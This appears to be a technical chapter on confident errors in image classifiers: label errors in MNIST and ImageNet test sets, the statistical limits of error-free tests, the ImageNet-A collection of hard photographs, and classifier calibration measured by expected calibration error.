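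## Confident errors found in test sets and collected photographs

Test images come from the data distribution itself, so a generator cannot have caused a classifier's error on one of them, though the label may be wrong. Booth and colleagues searched ordinary test sets for confident errors and attributed most of those they found among handwritten digits to wrong labels, but an independent check of the same digits confirmed far fewer labeling errors. Other researchers have collected thousands of photographs that a classifier gets wrong. These collections clearly show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often they occur.

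### Confident errors in three test sets

Booth and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find confident errors without their sampler, which generates likely images with a chosen confidence. They searched for test images on which the classifier gave a wrong class at least 85% confidence. They then relabelled by hand all the digits they found and ten items from each clothing class, except trousers, which had only three errors.

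| Test set | Images | Confident errors | Checked | Label wrong | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 84 | 84 | 60 | 24 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 802 | 93 | 42 | 51 |
| CLEVR (four targets) | 15,000 | 28 | – | 0 | 28 |

The CLEVR labels are certain because the scene description lists every object. For Fashion-MNIST, a caption in the paper gives 52 wrong labels, but the text and the table of counts both support 42.

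The clothing result is hard to extend to all 802 errors. A simple proportion would give about 360 wrong labels, but the sample has about the same number of images from each class, regardless of how many errors the class had, and the classes differed greatly. The classifier was at fault for all ten sampled errors on images labelled "ankle boot", but for only one of the ten labelled "sandal".

Ambiguous images were rarer than confident errors. Only 12 images of digits and 162 of clothing received between 40 and 60% confidence in each of two classes. This fits Booth and colleagues' conclusion that the digit classifier seldom splits its confidence on sharp images.

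### Disagreement about wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, including MNIST but not Fashion-MNIST. They got a prediction for each image from a classifier that had not been trained on it. They used these predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, choosing those whose given label had a probability furthest below that of the most likely alternative.

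Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the classifier's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

| Test set | Flagged | Label wrong | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

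Northcutt and colleagues reported 15 wrong labels on MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with the 60 that Booth and colleagues reported. The 15 are a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the method did not flag. But the method should flag confident errors, since the given label can have at most 15% probability when another class has 85%. The two groups used different networks, so they may not have singled out exactly the same digits. Even so, at least 45 of the 60 labels must have either escaped flagging or kept the support of three workers.

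The difference probably comes mostly from how people judged badly drawn digits. If a writer's "2" looks more like a "7", someone relabelling it may call the original label wrong, while a worker who sees "2" among the options may accept it. Booth and colleagues judged eight digits labelled "2" to be clearly other digits, already more than half the total that the crowd workers confirmed. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, the right label is the one that such a shape most often has, even if the writer intended another digit. To settle which labels are right, several people would have to label the digits without seeing either the original label or the classifier's answer.

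Until someone does this, the number of genuine errors is uncertain. Only 24 of the 84 errors are genuine under Booth and colleagues' labels, or 0.24% of the test set. If only 15 MNIST labels are wrong, at least 69 are genuine, or 0.69%. With 24 errors in a test set of this size, chance variation would put the underlying error rate between about 0.15% and 0.36%, so the labels are a larger source of uncertainty than the size of the test set.

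On ImageNet, the workers agreed on the classifier's label for 1,428 of the 2,916 images with wrong labels. For another 597, they agreed that both labels applied, usually because the photograph shows two objects. An inspector who counted all of these as confident mistakes would blame the classifier for many correct answers.

Wrong labels can also hide a model's mistakes, because a prediction that matches a wrong label counts as correct and won't turn up in a search for disagreements between predictions and labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and gave the corrected labels less often.

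Researchers are still studying ImageNet's labels, as the title of *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) suggests. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that one image–text model scored 77.0% on the original validation set and 87.1% on a cleaner version. If the cleaning removed difficult images as well as wrong labels, part of that gain comes from an easier test.

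### What a test without errors can rule out

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on N randomly chosen inputs. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

This falls to 5% when Np = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/N. For 10,000 test images the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a classifier with a perfect score could still make 300 errors per million images. By the same rule, Gilmer and colleagues' network, which made no errors on 10 million points from each sphere, could have an error rate of up to 3 in 10 million on each.

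None of the 15,000 CLEVR test images made the classifier wrongly report two cylinders with high confidence, but Booth and colleagues generated scenes that did. The test only limits the rate of this error to about one in 5,000, so it is consistent with such scenes existing.

The limit is much looser for any one kind of image. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class. A classifier that gets all 50 photographs of a class right could fail on up to 6% of that class. If only five of them show the object in snow, a perfect score on those five gives almost no information about the classifier's error rate on that class in snow.

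The calculation also assumes that the test images are correctly labeled and drawn independently from the distribution the classifier will be used on. If the workers' count is right, even a perfect classifier would appear to make about 15 errors on MNIST, five times the limit of 3 for a flawless result. Someone who wants to show that a classifier's error rate is below 0.1% therefore has to check the labels first.

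### Photographs that a classifier gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for errors far beyond the ImageNet test set. Their collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unmodified photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, such as Persian cats and candles, and left out overlapping ones such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They then selected photographs as follows:

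1. Download photographs of each class from iNaturalist, a site for nature observations, from the photo site Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo, using the labels and tags that users gave them.
2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if they get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx.
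4. Select by hand the photographs that are clear, of good quality and show only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The researchers chose 80 of these, although they say they could have selected hundreds more. The first filter kept 11% of the photographs, but this is not the classifiers' failure rate, because some of the photographs it kept may have had wrong labels or shown no visible dragonfly, and it discarded others that the classifiers got wrong on most crops.

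Ordinary classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on the usual ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%. The filter used the same architecture, so a low score is unsurprising, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filter, also scored only about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right. That estimate is for their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes to build the dataset, so other people might do worse.

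Several common remedies helped little. The scores below are from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Network | Change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 | training on pictures pasted together from two images | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | about ten times as much labelled data | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | more layers | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 | more layers and redesigned blocks | 22.4% |
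| DeiT-base | transformer | 28.2% |

Adversarial training did not help with these photographs, much as Stutz and colleagues had found for errors on the manifold. Training on the errors themselves did not help either. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class, still classified fewer than 2% of the rest correctly, so the errors do not come from a few simple confusions that a small number of extra examples can correct.

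Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found that classifiers applied some concepts too broadly, such as mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. The classifiers also relied heavily on colour and texture, and associated backgrounds with objects, such as snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In images of a swimming alligator, the prediction switched between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

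These explanations come mainly from looking at the photographs and at heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the classifier's answer. The evidence for the role of colour is stronger in one case, where the classifier confidently labelled an image a banana but labelled it correctly after the researchers changed its colours. A similar test for snow would compare the same object on snow and on grass.

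Newer models get most of ImageNet-A right. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model and 90.5% for SigLIP 2. Both models classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the classes, as CLIP does. *DINOv3* (2025) instead trains a simple linear classifier on each model's features. With this method, the Perception Encoder scores 89.0%, DINOv3 86.9% and SigLIP 2 84.6%. Small models still do much worse. The smallest Perception Encoder scores 62.4%.

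Scores near the human estimate show that high-dimensional geometry did not make these errors unavoidable. Large models may still make many errors on real photographs, since the filter was designed to find the weaknesses of ResNet-50. Finding a 2025 model's weaknesses would require filtering new photographs with that model. The Perception Encoder was also trained on 5.4 billion public images and captions, which could include some ImageNet-A photographs.

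### Whether selected photographs are still in-distribution

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-A as coming from a distribution unlike ImageNet's. Their evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, but only 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets.

A large distance between the sets does not mean that each photograph is improbable. If someone draws photographs from p(x) and keeps only those in the error set E, the result follows

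p(x | x ∈ E) = p(x) / μ(E) for x in E, and 0 elsewhere,

where μ(E) is the error rate. Selection changes the distribution of the collection but not the original density of any photograph in it. In the earlier example in the plane, the rule with its threshold at 1.05 fails on "plus" inputs between 1 and 1.05. A collection of these errors would look nothing like the full data, but each point in it has the same density as any other real input.

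FID probably exaggerates the difference further, because it uses features from a network trained to classify ImageNet. Photographs that confuse one such network may well have unusual features in another. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to ImageNet's own photographs and measure the distance between the two sets of errors.

That comparison would need more photographs than ImageNet's test set provides. Hendrycks and colleagues say they turned to other sources because the first filter would have left some classes with no images. Those sources are a second reason the sets differ, separate from selection. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ImageNet test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A small dragonfly half hidden by leaves may be rare in ImageNet but common on iNaturalist.

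Whether these errors are in-distribution depends on where the classifier will be used. Errors on the iNaturalist images are in-distribution for an app that identifies insects from users' photographs, because the images are close to its ordinary inputs, but many of these errors are not in-distribution for a classifier that will only see centred close-ups. Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't measure the failure rate in either case, because capping repeated confusions and selecting images by hand changed how often each kind of photograph appears.

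### How often confident predictions are wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

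where group b contains n_b of the N predictions.

Even a calibrated classifier makes confident errors. Booth and colleagues found 84 errors among MNIST digits classified with at least 85% confidence. If there were 9,900 such digits, the error rate would be 0.85%, as expected from a calibrated classifier whose confidence on them averaged 99.15%. The clothing classifier made 802 errors with at least 85% confidence on 10,000 images, so at least 8% of its confident predictions disagreed with the label. It could be calibrated against those labels only if its confidence in those predictions averaged 92% or less.

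*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that for years most studies found neural networks to be overconfident. The usual explanation is that large networks can memorise their training data and keep increasing their confidence on it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% on ImageNet and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. If it was too low in every confidence group used to compute the ECE, its average confidence was about 77%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

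ECE alone does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error for two-class predictions into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the total. But any such average can hide a consistent failure. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 photographs 99% confidence and is wrong only on the 100 that show snowy scenes without a shovel. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level even though it gets every photograph of this recognisable kind wrong.

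On ImageNet-A, Hekler and colleagues found that older networks became extremely overconfident, while newer ones stayed close to calibrated or became slightly overconfident. ConvNeXt remained underconfident. Selection explains part of this difference. If a calibrated classifier makes a set of predictions with 90% confidence and only the errors are kept, accuracy drops to zero while confidence stays at 90%. ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so it has this effect on ResNet-50 and, to a lesser degree, on any network that makes similar mistakes.

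Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ordinary photographs whether or not they make a classifier fail. As the corruptions became stronger, the older networks' calibration worsened. The newer networks' calibration improved because their confidence had been too low, and their accuracy fell towards it.

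Correcting a classifier's calibration can also change how many confident errors an inspector finds. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all the classifier's scores by one constant. It reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016 without changing any predicted class. For an underconfident network, the correction raises confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones, so more errors pass a threshold such as 85%. The correction can also fail when the images change. It increased the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 on photographs at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

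Results on ImageNet may not carry over to specialised uses. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new. An inspector would therefore need to measure a medical classifier's calibration on images from the clinic and equipment it will be used with before relying on its confidence.
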